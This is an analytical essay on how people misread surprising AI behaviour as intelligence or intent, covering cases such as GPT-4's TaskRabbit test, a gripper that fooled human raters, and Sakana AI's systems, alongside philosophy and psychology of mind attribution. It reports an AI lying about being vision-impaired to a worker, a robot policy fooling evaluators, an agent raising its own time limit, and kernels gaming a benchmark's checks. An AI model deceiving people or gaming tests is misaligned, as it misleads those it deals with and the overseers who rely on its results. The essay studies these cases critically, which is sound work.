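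The strangeness of a move that no strong player would make doesn't show whether it is a blunder or a discovery. Kasparov apparently leaned toward seeing insight in Deep Blue's strange move, while Go players leaned toward seeing AlphaGo's Move 37 as a mistake. It took evidence beyond the moves themselves to show that these readings were wrong. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's developers, knew how the program had failed. Players later adopted the idea behind Move 37, which is better evidence that the move was good than AlphaGo's win, since a program can win despite a bad move.

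### The gripper that only seemed to grasp

Observers of Hans and Deep Blue judged a finished performance, but in an experiment by OpenAI and DeepMind, the observers' judgements were part of the training. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a method for tasks where success is easy to recognise but hard to score. A person watches two short clips of the agent and picks the one that looks closer to the goal. The program infers a reward function that would explain the person's choices, the agent trains on that reward, and the person then judges new clips. With about 900 choices, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip.

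Another simulated robot was supposed to pick up objects. It learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, and the raters approved because this looked like a grasp from that angle.

The raters misjudged depth in a flat picture, a mistake that did not depend on any view about the robot's mind. Suppose that in two early clips the arm waves aimlessly, and in one it happens to pass in front of the object. That clip looks slightly more like grasping, so the rater picks it, and the program raises the reward for putting the gripper there. Further rounds refine the position. In this way, the procedure strengthened whatever consistently fooled the raters.

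OpenAI wrote that agents trained this way may adopt policies that "trick the evaluators", and Dharna and colleagues write of a model led to "deceptively shape what that person sees". This wording could lead readers to a second misreading, that the robot intended to deceive, though it had only a reward to learn from, like the NetHack agent. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth. The account is firsthand, but it consists of a short passage and an animation, and it does not report how many raters were mistaken or how often.

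### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4, released in March 2023, briefly described a test by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies AI safety. The model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated programs. The worker asked, half joking, whether he was talking to a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and he sent the solution.

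Cox's Vice article *GPT-4 Hired Unwitting TaskRabbit Worker By Pretending to Be ‘Vision-Impaired’ Human* reported that GPT-4 had deceived a real person "to get what it wanted done". Futurism called the episode "a terrifying example of an algorithm being able to escape human control". The AI Incident Database, which catalogues harms from AI, classifies it as AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones. However, Cox also warned that some details were unclear and reported that the testers had found GPT-4 "ineffective" at replicating itself or acquiring resources.

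The Alignment Research Center's *The TaskRabbit example*, an annotated transcript published later, shows that the opening prompt told the model it could not solve CAPTCHAs and instructed it to hire a human to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service. The prompt also supplied a TaskRabbit login, a debit card and a false name, Mary Brown. A researcher did the typing and clicking because the model had no browser. The worker opened the account, but another CAPTCHA blocked the model when it tried to log in. The model proposed giving the puzzle to another copy of itself, and the researcher replaced this idea with a line of reasoning that pointed the model back to the worker. People therefore supplied both the plan to hire someone and the hint to ask him about the puzzle.

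The model came up with the lie itself. Before replying, it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse, and then it chose the excuse. Futurism attributed the decision to hide being a robot to the prompt. The same article thus exaggerated the model's independence while attributing to people the one troubling step that the model took by itself. The trick also achieved less than the headlines implied. The puzzle had expired by the time the model entered the worker's last answer, and the researcher ended the test there.

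The Alignment Research Center says it helped GPT-4 past such obstacles to explore abilities just beyond the reach of current systems. That is a sensible aim for a safety test, but it means the episode couldn't show what GPT-4 would have done without help.

Crooked Timber's *Half-Baked Thoughts On Whether We Should Fear AI* (2023) questions whether even GPT-4's lie counts as a lie. The writer grants that readers can't help seeing a machine sneakily fooling someone, and asks why they should trust that impression. The doubt is fair, but it is weaker here than for the gripper, because GPT-4 wrote that it needed an excuse and then made a false statement that suited the worker's question and the persona it had been given. This is deception, at least in behaviour. Dharna and colleagues go further and say the incident "proved" a competency for social manipulation. One exchange is limited evidence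 for that, especially since the worker had already opened the account and solved one puzzle before he asked his question.

### Sakana AI's two systems

In August 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI presented the AI Scientist, a system of language models that proposes machine-learning experiments, writes and runs the code, and drafts a paper. Sakana reported that when some experiments ran past their time limit, the system tried to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. The company described this as the system modifying its own code, and some news outlets repeated the phrase.

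The system was editing the code that ran the experiments, which was its job, and the language model itself stayed the same. The phrase wrongly suggests a machine rewriting itself to gain more freedom. When a run failed or timed out, the system received the error and had to fix the code and try again. Raising the time limit is one obvious way to clear a time-out error, and a hurried programmer might do the same. The attempt does suggest that the system could connect an error to the setting that caused it, which the boat in CoastRunners didn't need to do, but it is poor evidence that the system wanted to keep running. The case also rests on Sakana's own brief account.

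Sakana's experts misread the results of their own system, the AI CUDA Engineer. It was a search loop in which language models wrote kernels, small programs that each perform one operation on a graphics chip. The system tested many versions of each kernel and built on the fastest. *The AI CUDA Engineer*, the company's paper, reported improvements on 186 of 250 tasks, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times and gains of 50 times or more on a few operations. Coverage emphasized the larger gains. The technology site Hackster ran the headline *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, and Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, quoted the same range while noting that some of the kernels had turned out to be bogus.

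Outsiders found the problem within days. According to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*, a repost of a news report from that week, one user measured a threefold slowdown where Sakana had claimed a speed-up. In a statement quoted in Bizety's *Cool Startup*, Sakana thanked a reader for discovering that the system had found a way to "cheat". It apologised and promised to revise the paper.

Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to a benchmark for GPU kernels, describes a common trick in which the kernel computes nothing. The evaluation code reads the output from memory that still holds an earlier correct answer, so it passes the kernel. Because doing nothing takes almost no time, such a kernel runs faster than any that does the work. Ranking results by speed therefore puts exploits at the top, where headline figures come from. A median is much less sensitive to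 a few bogus results, so Sakana's median speedup of 1.52 was a better guide than its headline figure of 100, though bogus kernels may have raised the median too.

Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, described the same failure without calling it a cheat, writing that Sakana's original code was "wrong in [a] subtle way". Both descriptions fit the facts, but "cheat" makes a gap in the company's checking sound like cunning by the system. The news report's claim that the system "didn't work" went too far the other way, since Clark found some of its results impressive. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 study, is more informative because it compares gains in an agent's own score with gains in actual performance. It analyses thousands of runs by coding agents and tests their code on real tasks that the researchers had held back.

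### Seeing the result without the process

Nearly all these observers saw a result and had to guess how it came about. How quickly they were corrected depended largely on how soon someone could examine the process. Sakana released its kernels along with its claims, and outsiders exposed the false ones within days. The TaskRabbit transcript appeared only after the story had spread, and Campbell's explanation of the bug reached the public fifteen years after the match. But some observers missed the explanation even when they had access to it. Sakana's staff had every kernel, and thousands of spectators could see von Osten move his head.

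Expertise changed the kind of mistake people made. A casual viewer would have seen nothing odd in Deep Blue's 44th move or AlphaGo's 37th. Kasparov and the Go professionals noticed these moves because they knew what normal play looked like, and then had to explain something outside their experience. Similarly, the circus manager who watched von Osten knew the signals that trainers use, but von Osten's horse, Hans, was responding to a different one. Expert errors of this type tend to be specific enough to test, such as the claim that a horse can count or that a move was a slip.

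People who read about GPT-4 in the news lacked the experts' background and relied on a summary of a summary. They mostly misunderstood who had done what, because the summaries left out the prompt and the researcher's hints. They also had less reason to doubt a sweeping conclusion, and took one lie told in a supervised test as an escape from human control. Experts can also read purpose into things, as experiments on scientists working under time pressure have found.

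The people who corrected these misreadings usually knew about the process behind the performance, and seldom relied on skill at the performance itself. Campbell had helped to build Deep Blue, and Beyer read Sakana's code. Pfungst was not a horseman, but Stumpf credits Pfungst's laboratory work with making him quick to see very small, brief movements. By contrast, Schillings told many of the horse's later visitors exactly what movements to look for, and they repeatedly reported seeing none.

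## Why the inference seems sound and where it fails

People who infer understanding from an exploit are using a method that works well in everyday life. They watch what someone does, infer what that person wants and believes, and expect them to keep acting accordingly. This method depends on assumptions that usually hold for people but often fail for optimizers. The most damaging assumption is about how many attempts came before the success.

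### Predicting by assuming beliefs and desires

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of nature, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, we assume that a thing will work as designed, so we can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act to get what it wants.

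The intentional stance is a powerful way to predict behavior. Dennett imagines someone overhearing a phone call in which a woman learns that her husband is bringing his boss to dinner and asks him to pick up some wine. The listener can predict that a car will stop outside within the hour and that two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. A physicist could not feasibly calculate this from the motions of particles. The stance also works on chess computers and, to a small extent, on lightning. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning "always wants to find the best way to ground", which was a useful way to think about protecting a water pump.

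Exploits push observers towards this stance. Someone who watches the CoastRunners boat probably starts from the design stance and expects it to race. The boat circles a lagoon instead, so that prediction fails, and few viewers could predict anything from the network's internal numbers. The idea that the boat wants points and knows the targets will return then fits every turn it makes. (The design stance would have done just as well if the viewer had started from the scoring rule instead of the designers' hopes.)

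But it is easy to find beliefs and desires that fit behaviour we have already seen. Dennett's example is the lectern in his lecture room. If we suppose that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there, we can correctly predict that it will not move. The prediction is worthless, because we already knew it would not move and chose its beliefs and desires to match. The story about the boat has the same weakness until somebody uses it to predict something new, such as that the boat will follow the targets to another part of the lagoon.

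Dennett's standard for real belief is high. His earlier *Intentional Systems* (1971) dealt with systems whose behaviour people can "at least sometimes" explain and predict from the intentional stance. By 1981 a true believer had to be "reliably and voluminously predictable" from that stance, and one clip can't establish that. He also argues that a simple thermostat barely qualifies because it has no concept of heat: an engineer could connect the same mechanism to a water tank and it would regulate the water just as well. A system with richer senses and more ways of acting is harder to transplant because it registers changes in its surroundings and adjusts, and perturbation tests check for much the same ability.

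Dennett would not dismiss every exploit, though, because he holds that a system that meets his standard is a believer in the fullest sense. If the boat had adapted whenever someone moved or slowed the targets, he would presumably have let us say that it knew where they were, even though it had learned by trial and error. A system's history doesn't settle whether it understands, but it does affect how strongly a single success supports that conclusion.

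### Working backwards from actions to goals

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned the intentional stance into a calculation. (This is Chris Baker, not the Baker of the hide-and-seek study.) A planner starts from a goal and works out which actions would reach it. An observer has to run this in reverse, and Bayes' rule gives the way to do it:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

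The left side is the probability of a goal after we see the action. It is proportional to the probability that an agent with that goal would take the action, multiplied by the probability of the goal before we saw the action. The middle term is based on the assumption that each step carries a penalty and that agents usually choose routes with a low total penalty, with some noise. The probability of a step is proportional to exp(β × value), where the value is higher when the remaining penalty is lower. A large β describes an agent that nearly always takes the best step.

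In one experiment, 16 people watched animated dots move through simple mazes and judged which of three marked places each dot was heading for. In some mazes the wall had a gap. When a dot went round the wall although the gap offered a shorter way to place B, people quickly judged B less likely, because a dot on its way to B would have used the gap. The model's estimate for B also fell quickly. In another experiment, 23 people predicted the dot's route from a new starting point. Their ratings correlated at 0.97 with the predictions of a model that allowed for intermediate goals, and at about zero with those of a model that didn't.

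So people are good at this, at least in mazes. However, the calculation assumes that the dot has a goal, and someone watching an exploit needs to find out whether there is one. The researchers told participants that the dots were intelligent aliens, and the model only compared one goal with another. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum acknowledge this and propose a further level of inference, which would compare intentional agents with inanimate objects and with living things that act without intentions. For an exploit, the comparison also needs to include the product of a long search.

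They also point out that an observer can explain any path perfectly by inventing enough intermediate goals along it. Seeing paths from several starting points helps solve this problem. Someone who stops at the same shop on the way home from work, from the doctor and from a meeting across town almost certainly means to go there. The participants also became surer of an intermediate goal when the dot made the same detour from several places. A single clip of an exploit shows only one starting point, so a viewer can't make this comparison.

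### The missing number of attempts

Suppose a stranger walks up to a safe with a six-digit combination and opens it on the first try. A random guess would work only once in a million times, so we conclude that she knew the number. Now suppose a machine opens the safe after trying combinations all week. An observer who doesn't know about the earlier attempts will conclude just as confidently that the machine knew the number.

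People get few tries at most things, so when a person does something improbable and useful, we can mostly ignore blind luck and seldom need to ask how many attempts they made. Optimizers don't have this limit. The hide-and-seek agents, for example, played 380 million games before they began to surf on boxes.

An invented example shows how much the number matters. A game contains a glitch worth a very high score, and a blind search has one chance in a million of triggering it on each attempt. The probability that the search finds it at least once in N attempts is

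1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ᴺ

which is about 0.001 for 1,000 attempts and about 0.99995 for 10 million. Suppose that an agent that understood the game would find the glitch with probability 0.1. Suppose also that an observer, before watching, puts the odds of understanding at 1 to 9, or a 10 percent chance. Bayes' rule then gives

new odds = old odds × P(exploit | understanding) / P(exploit | blind search)

If the observer assumes 1,000 attempts, the new odds are 1/9 × 0.1/0.001, or about 11 to 1 in favour of understanding. If there were really 10 million attempts, the odds are about 90 to 1 against it.

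| Attempts | Chance that blind search finds the glitch | Probability of understanding after seeing the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 92% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 53% |
| 100,000 | 0.095 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.63 | 1.7% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.99995 | 1.1% |

The observer who reaches 92 percent updated correctly from her starting estimate of about 10 percent, but she assumed the wrong number of attempts. Even a little doubt about that number would have prevented the error. If she had assigned a 10 percent probability to there having been 10 million attempts and 90 percent to there having been 1,000, her estimate after seeing the exploit would still have been about 10 percent.

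The 1 percent figure is unfairly low because it compares a blind search that gets 10 million attempts with an understanding agent whose chance of success stays at 0.1. An agent that understood the game would almost certainly find the glitch too if it got 10 million attempts. The exploit would then be equally probable with or without understanding, so it would not be evidence either way, and the observer's estimate should stay at 10 percent.

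Graded reward can mislead even an observer who knows the number of attempts. Suppose triggering the glitch takes six correct moves in a row, each with a one in ten chance, so the chance of getting all six is again one in a million. If the score rises with each correct move and the search keeps whatever raised the score, it needs about ten attempts per move, or roughly 60 in all. Then 1,000 attempts are plenty, but an observer who counted them correctly will still be far too impressed, because the score provided the information about which step to take next. Sims's toppling creatures benefited from this effect, since every bit of extra height earned a little more speed.

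This works only where partial progress raises the score. A search for a six-digit combination gets no credit for five correct digits, so it has to find all six at once.

Publishing only the best clip also misleads observers. If a network triggers a glitch in one game out of ten, and its makers record 30 games and publish the best, the clip will show a success about 96 percent of the time, because 1 − 0.9³⁰ is about 0.96. A network that succeeded every time would always produce such a clip, so the clip barely helps observers distinguish a reliable skill from a fluke. They could easily tell the difference from all 30 recordings. Collections of surprising cases add another round of selection, across many laboratories.

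### What one environment shows about generality

Inferring broad ability from one clever act also works fairly well for people. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and later researchers found the same pattern across many kinds of mental test. So if a stranger solves a hard puzzle, we have some reason to expect that she can solve a different one. Trained networks need not show this correlation. A network trained only on a boat race may be excellent at it and have no way to attempt a crossword.

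Formal measures of intelligence make the gap easier to see. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale with a maximum of 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simpler environments get more weight. Nobody can compute K exactly, which makes the formula a definition more than a practical test.

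One environment can add at most 2^(−K) to the total, where K is the length in bits of its shortest program. If a game's shortest program were 1,000 bits long, which is tiny for a commercial game, perfect play would add about 10⁻³⁰¹. Readers may reject this weighting because it makes very simple environments count for nearly everything. But any weighting spread over many environments gives a single game only a small share of the total, and an agent can earn that share while failing everywhere else.

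The formula also doesn't distinguish exploits from intended solutions, because V counts reward from any source. The boat's points count in full, even though it never finished the race.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues against measuring intelligence by skill, because a developer can reach almost any level of skill at a fixed task with enough training or built-in knowledge. It instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Roughly, for each of a range of tasks, the measure divides how far the system had to generalize by the sum of its built-in knowledge and experience, then averages the results. A system that found a glitch after ten games would score higher than one that needed ten million, even if their final play looked identical. The measure therefore depends on the number of attempts, which the observer in the invented example got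 wrong, so an observer who sees only the final play cannot apply it.

### Surprise as a sign of mind

Exploits surprise the people who built the system, and some observers take this surprise as evidence of general intelligence. They reason that a machine merely following its program could not do something its programmers never thought of.

Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a design for a mechanical computer, had "no pretensions to originate anything". Turing (1950) considered a version of her objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise, and replied that machines surprised him very often. He attributed this largely to his own hurried calculations. He thought the objection came from a fallacy especially common among philosophers and mathematicians, the assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. Similarly,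 someone could write the scoring rule for CoastRunners without seeing that circling in the lagoon would score higher than racing.

Turing also gave an example of a small program with unpredictable answers. He wrote it for the Manchester computer using only 1,000 units of storage, and it answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict the next one. Nobody would say this program has a mind. Experiments have since found that people are more inclined to see minds in machines that behave unpredictably, but unpredictability is poor evidence of a mind.

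Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci, in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001), tried to build a better test out of the same idea. They complained that Turing's own test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, rewards programmers for tricking the judges. Their Lovelace test considers instead what the machine's designer can explain. Bringsjord, in *Is It Possible to Build Dramatically Compelling Interactive Digital Entertainment*, sets out the conditions. A machine passes if:

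- it produces some output, such as a story or a proof;
- the output comes from processes that it can repeat, and not from a fluke hardware error;
- the designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain the output by appeal to the machine's architecture, stored knowledge and core functions.

The test is much stricter than asking whether the designer is surprised, because the designer may take a year or two to explain the result. Bringsjord imagines a theorem-proving program that settles a problem mathematicians have struggled with for decades, and the media call the machine "brilliant". The program fails the test because its designer can point to the axioms it received, its rules of inference and its search algorithm. The boat in CoastRunners would fail for a similar reason. The Q*bert network is a little more interesting because the researchers never found out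 why the game awarded the points, but they could still explain how the network came to play as it did.

The 2001 paper also rules out bugs. In a passage quoted at length in the blog post *The Lovelace Test Responds* (2015), a factory robot mistakenly attaches a spare tyre to a car's bumper, and some designers see the result as the start of a new kind of vehicle. Bringsjord and his co-authors deny that the robot originated anything. The blogger asks who deserves the credit if the designers didn't think of it either. A reasonable answer is that the designers recognised the value of an accident, much as Krenn and Zeilinger worked out what was valuable in their program's optical arrangement. A later article about the test, Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020), makes the same point in a subheading: "Surprising results do not equate to creativity."

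Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, reports the objection that no machine could ever pass the original Lovelace Test. Anyone able to build the machine could, with enough time, explain its output or, for a learning system, work out what data would have produced it. When an optimizer builds the machine, the opposite worry, that the test is too easy to pass, seems just as serious. If "training strengthened whatever scored well" counts as an explanation, everything fails. If the designer has to give a detailed account, something as limited as Thompson's evolved chip might pass, then fail once an engineer worked out how it told two tones apart, even though the chip itself had not changed.

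That makes the Lovelace test largely a measure of what the designer knows. Dennett imagines Martians so good at physics that they can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers without attributing any beliefs to him. The stockbroker would still have beliefs. Likewise, explaining how a machine works can remove surprise as a reason to infer a mind, but it can't by itself show that the machine lacks understanding.

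Riedl's replacement test does not depend on the designer's ignorance. An evaluator chooses a type of work, such as a story, and sets conditions that it must meet, for example that aliens abduct a boy, and a girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat. A referee checks that an average person could meet them. The evaluator then adds conditions until the machine fails, and the machine's score is the average number of challenges it passed. This is better evidence than a surprising result because the evaluator can choose demands that the machine is unlikely to have met before. However, the test works only for machines that can take instructions, which excludes a boat-steering network.

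### Easy to build, hard to explain

In his 1984 book *Vehicles*, the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined a series of simple machines whose behaviour looks like the work of a mind. One early vehicle has two light sensors at the front and a motor for each rear wheel. Each sensor drives the motor on the opposite side, faster in brighter light. If a lamp stands to the left, the left sensor receives more light and the right wheel speeds up. The vehicle turns towards the lamp and hits it at speed, as though attacking. If each sensor drives the motor on its own side instead, the vehicle veers away from the lamp as though afraid of it.

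An observer who saw only the movements might think that the vehicle recognises lamps and dislikes them. *Braitenberg Vehicles*, a page by a programmer who built a simulator of them, cites Braitenberg's "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention", which holds that making a mechanism that behaves in a certain way is easier than working out the mechanism from the behaviour. One reason, as *Braitenberg's "Vehicles"* notes, is that many different machines can produce the same behaviour. Braitenberg also wrote that "when we analyze a mechanism we tend to over estimate its complexity", as quoted in Robohub's *Simple robots, complex behaviors* (2015).

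These are thought experiments, although Shalizi observes in a review of the book that engineers could build all of the vehicles and had built very similar ones by the 1950s. The vehicles prove that simple wiring can produce behaviour that looks purposeful. They don't prove that observers usually overestimate the intelligence behind such behaviour, and the Go professionals who took Move 37 for a mistake underestimated it. If many mechanisms fit one behaviour, some may involve understanding, so the argument doesn't justify dismissing an exploit without looking further.

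Optimizers make Braitenberg's problem worse because even the builders have to analyse the result from outside. Braitenberg knew how his vehicles worked because he had designed their wiring. The team behind the Q*bert player wrote only the search that set the network's parameters, so knowing the training method only partly explained how the network worked.

### Paley's watch

William Paley's *Natural Theology* (1802) contains the most famous argument that clever arrangement implies a mind. Paley argued that if we found a watch on a heath, we would see that its parts work together to tell the time and conclude that somebody had made it. He reasoned that the parts of an eye work together at least as well, so the eye must have a maker too.

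Paley was right to infer a watchmaker from the watch, because chance does not assemble watches and we know that watchmakers exist. Charles Darwin later explained the eye without a designer or enormous luck. Offspring vary, the variants that see slightly better leave more descendants, and small improvements add up over many generations. An optimizer can find the six moves in the invented game in the same way if the score rewards each one. Paley's argument about the eye and the inference from the six moves to general intelligence both fail because they treat a single stroke of luck as the only alternative to a mind.

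Paley considered something like selection, the idea that the creatures we see are the survivors of countless forms, most of which perished because they were badly made. He rejected it partly because he could see no such experiments going on in nature. A viewer who sees one polished clip is in much the same position, because they can't see the failed attempts that would explain it.

The comparison is imperfect because Paley placed the mind outside the eye, in its maker. Exploits do have human makers, but everyone knows that these makers did not intend the result, so observers tend to look for the mind inside the machine instead. Natural selection shows why they need not look there either, since it produced an eye that is very well suited to seeing but understands nothing about light.

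### Is powerful search a form of intelligence?

Some people accept this account of blind search but still think the observers were right, because they consider a process intelligent if it finds what no engineer could, whatever its methods. Braitenberg came close to this view. A reader's review on Slashdot quotes him calling chance, in the context of natural selection, "a source of intelligence". The reviewer concluded that natural selection is more intelligent than any human who ever lived.

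Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence concerns results and does not restrict how an agent gets them. If intelligence means finding high-scoring solutions in many environments, a good search method has some intelligence. The evolution strategy behind the Q*bert player, for example, trained networks for eight different games, a breadth that no single network had.

An exploit may be evidence that the search that found it is intelligent, but someone watching a clip usually attributes the intelligence to the boat or robot on the screen. The trained network does not inherit the breadth of the method that produced it, just as an eye does not inherit the inventiveness of evolution, so anyone who relies on that network in a new game will be disappointed.

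A second difference appears when the problem changes. Suppose the designers of the invented game move the glitch, so that a blind search again has one chance in a million per attempt. The search will need another million attempts on average, because its earlier success doesn't help. An agent that understood why the first glitch worked might need only a few. Chollet's measure would then score the agent much higher than the search, although both found the first glitch.

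Turing drew a similar contrast in 1950, comparing the training of a machine to evolution. He called the survival of the fittest a slow way to measure advantages and expected an intelligent experimenter to do better. An experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it, and so isn't limited to random changes. Most people have this tracing of causes in mind when they speak of understanding, and blind search gets its results without it.

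Many systems fall between these extremes. A chess program tries out moves on an internal model of the game before it plays one, so it can look ahead and choose sensibly even from a position it has never met. That meets this report's definition of understanding, at least for chess, and the fact that the program works by searching would be a poor reason to deny it. The random changes that produced Sims's falling towers were also a search, so an observer has to find out which kind of search took place and whether it still works when the conditions change.

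## Experiments on when people see minds in moving things and machines

In 1944 two psychologists reported that people who watched moving cardboard triangles described them as if they had motives. Several later researchers found that unpredictable behaviour strengthens this tendency. Exploits usually surprise observers, so they are probably more likely than ordinary successes to look like the work of a mind. The experiments are much weaker evidence about whether people also judge the machine to be capable.

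### Two triangles and a circle

Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel of Smith College made a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a rectangle. Part of its side opens and closes like a door. They cut the shapes from cardboard and moved them slightly between exposures. They showed the film to three groups of undergraduate women (*An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, 1944).

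They asked the 34 people in the first group only to write down what happened. One woman described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, though she once called the large triangle "he". The other 33 wrote about living things, usually people but birds in two cases, and 19 of them told a connected story. In a typical story, a man has planned to meet a girl, she arrives with another man, and the two men fight.

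The second group, of 36, was told to treat the shapes as people, so it proves nothing that they did, but their answers show what they based their judgements on. All but one called the large triangle aggressive or something similar. Thirteen described the small triangle with words such as "clever", "crafty" or "intellectual", and three called the large one stupid. Heider and Simmel trace the judgements of cleverness and stupidity to one incident, in which the small triangle and the disc shut the large triangle in the house and it can't get out. These viewers inferred intelligence from success in a single scene, much as the viewer of an exploit does.

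The third group, of 44 people, saw the film backwards. All but two again described human actions, but their stories varied far more. In one, the large triangle is a prisoner whose executioner has come for him, and in another it is a father arguing with his wife about their child. People seem to see characters in moving shapes readily, even when they disagree about what the characters are doing.

The viewers of the forward film were not exactly wrong, though, because the movements did reflect someone's intentions. Heider and Simmel had moved the shapes by hand to act out the fight and chase that the viewers saw. Nobody choreographed the CoastRunners boat, so a viewer who interprets its movements the same way has no author's plan to find.

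People can also write a story about a triangle without believing it. One woman, evidently enjoying herself, introduced the small triangle and the disc as "Lovers in the two-dimensional world, no doubt". Heider and Simmel used words like "fight" and "chase" in their own description because a purely geometrical one would have been too hard to follow. Their study has more than 3,000 citations, and much of the later literature depends on its one short film. *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes*, a recent attempt to reproduce the study with new animations, points out that many later researchers kept using the original.

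### Efficient movement

Infants can't describe what they see, so researchers measure how long they look at something, assuming they look longer at what they did not expect. In 1995 György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and their colleagues showed 12-month-olds a small circle that jumped over a barrier to reach a larger circle. They repeated this until the infants lost interest, and then removed the barrier. In some of the new scenes the small circle made the same jump with nothing in its way, and in others it went straight across. The infants looked longer at the jump, even though they had seen it many times and the straight path was new.

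Other infants had watched the same jump with the barrier out of the way, so the jump was pointless from the start. They showed no such preference. The researchers concluded that the first group had seen the circle as pursuing a goal and expected it to take the most efficient route available. In *Attribution of Selfhood Based on Simple Behavioral Cues*, Pohl, Nikolovska and colleagues (2026) summarize this work as showing that, by about their first birthday, infants ascribe intentions to actions only when the actions are efficient.

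Optimizers are good at producing efficient movement, such as the boat's well-timed circle. If viewers have guessed that the boat is after the targets, its path looks like the efficient pursuit of a goal, which is the cue that infants respond to. If they still think the boat is racing, the path looks very inefficient. This may be part of why exploits often look like blunders until someone explains where the points come from, and then look clever.

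### The need to explain

People don't see minds everywhere to the same degree. Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed a theory of when they do in *On seeing human* (2007). It has three factors:

- *Elicited agent knowledge*: how readily ideas about humans come to mind, and how well they seem to apply. A robot with a face brings them to mind more than a box on wheels does.
- *Effectance motivation*: the wish to understand, predict and control what is going on around us.
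- *Sociality motivation*: the wish for company. Lonely people should see more human traits in pets and gadgets.

The second factor matters most for exploits. Observers need no further explanation for something that behaves predictably, but they can explain strange behavior by beliefs and desires, which every adult has long practice in using. The theory therefore predicts that people will anthropomorphize a thing more when they can't predict its behavior and when they have a reason to try. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, a more recent account of how people perceive robots, adds that the effect should be stronger when people are anxious about the uncertainty and when it is important to predict correctly.

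Harris (2020) writes that people are more likely to anthropomorphize things that do not function as intended, because blaming a thing's mind lets them keep a sense of control. An exploit clip, such as one of a racing boat that does not race, seems to fit this description well.

Justin Barrett and Amanda Johnson (2003) had people describe marbles that an electromagnet moved around. People who controlled the magnet rarely described the marbles as having intentions, while those who did not control it did so significantly more often, even though the marbles were the same for both groups. The experiment does not quite isolate the effect of being able to predict the movements, because the people who controlled the magnet also knew what was moving the marbles. Most people who watch a system use an exploit cannot predict what it will do and do not know what causes its behavior.

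*Making Meaning by Seeing Human* (Waytz, 2013) reviews this experiment and several others. In a 2008 study by Epley and his colleagues, participants watched a video of two dogs, one of which moved more predictably than the other, and rated the less predictable dog as more humanlike. Participants who had scored high on a questionnaire about their desire for control gave both dogs higher ratings.

Carey Morewedge (2009) had people play games for money against an unknown opponent. When they lost money or got an unfair share, they were more likely to conclude that the opponent was an intentional agent and not a mindless computer. According to Waytz, this is because bad outcomes call for more explanation than good ones. An exploit is a bad outcome for the engineers who wanted the task done, so they may be more inclined to see intention in it than someone who comes across a clip of it online and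 has lost nothing.

*Effects of anticipated human-robot interaction and predictability of robot behavior* (Eyssel, Kuchenbrandt and Bobinger, 2011) compared people who expected to interact with an unpredictable robot, people who expected to interact with a predictable one, and people who expected no interaction. The first group anthropomorphized the robot most. The role of expected interaction limits how far the result applies to exploit videos, whose viewers will almost never have to deal with the machine they are watching.

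### Malfunctioning computers and unpredictable robots

*Making sense by making sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) is the largest single test of the theory's second factor. It began with a survey in which participants reported how often their computers malfunctioned and how far they thought of them as having minds. Those who reported more malfunctions attributed more mind to their computers. This is only a correlation, and the influence could run the other way, since someone who thinks of a laptop as moody may notice and remember more of its malfunctions.

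Three of the studies dealt with this problem by presenting gadgets and robots that behaved either predictably or unpredictably. In one version, participants read descriptions of how the gadgets behaved. In all three, people attributed more mental states to the unpredictable machines.

Ratings like these are hard to interpret. English speakers say that an erratic machine has "a mind of its own" without meaning it literally, so a participant who agrees that an unreliable gadget has intentions may mean little more than that it is unreliable. The researchers also had brain imaging evidence, which doesn't depend on words. Regions associated with thinking about other minds were more active when participants evaluated the unpredictable machines, which makes it less likely that the ratings reflected only a figure of speech. This does not show that anyone believed a gadget could think, since people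 presumably also think about minds when they follow a novel or a cartoon.

A further study varied the observers' motivation. Everyone watched videos of the same robot, but the experimenters paid some people, chosen at random, to predict what it would do. Those people anthropomorphized the robot more. This is the series' best evidence for the theory, because the robot's behaviour was the same for both groups and so can't explain the difference. It also suggests that trying hard to predict what a machine will do next, as a researcher looking at a strange result does, can by itself make the machine seem more like a person.

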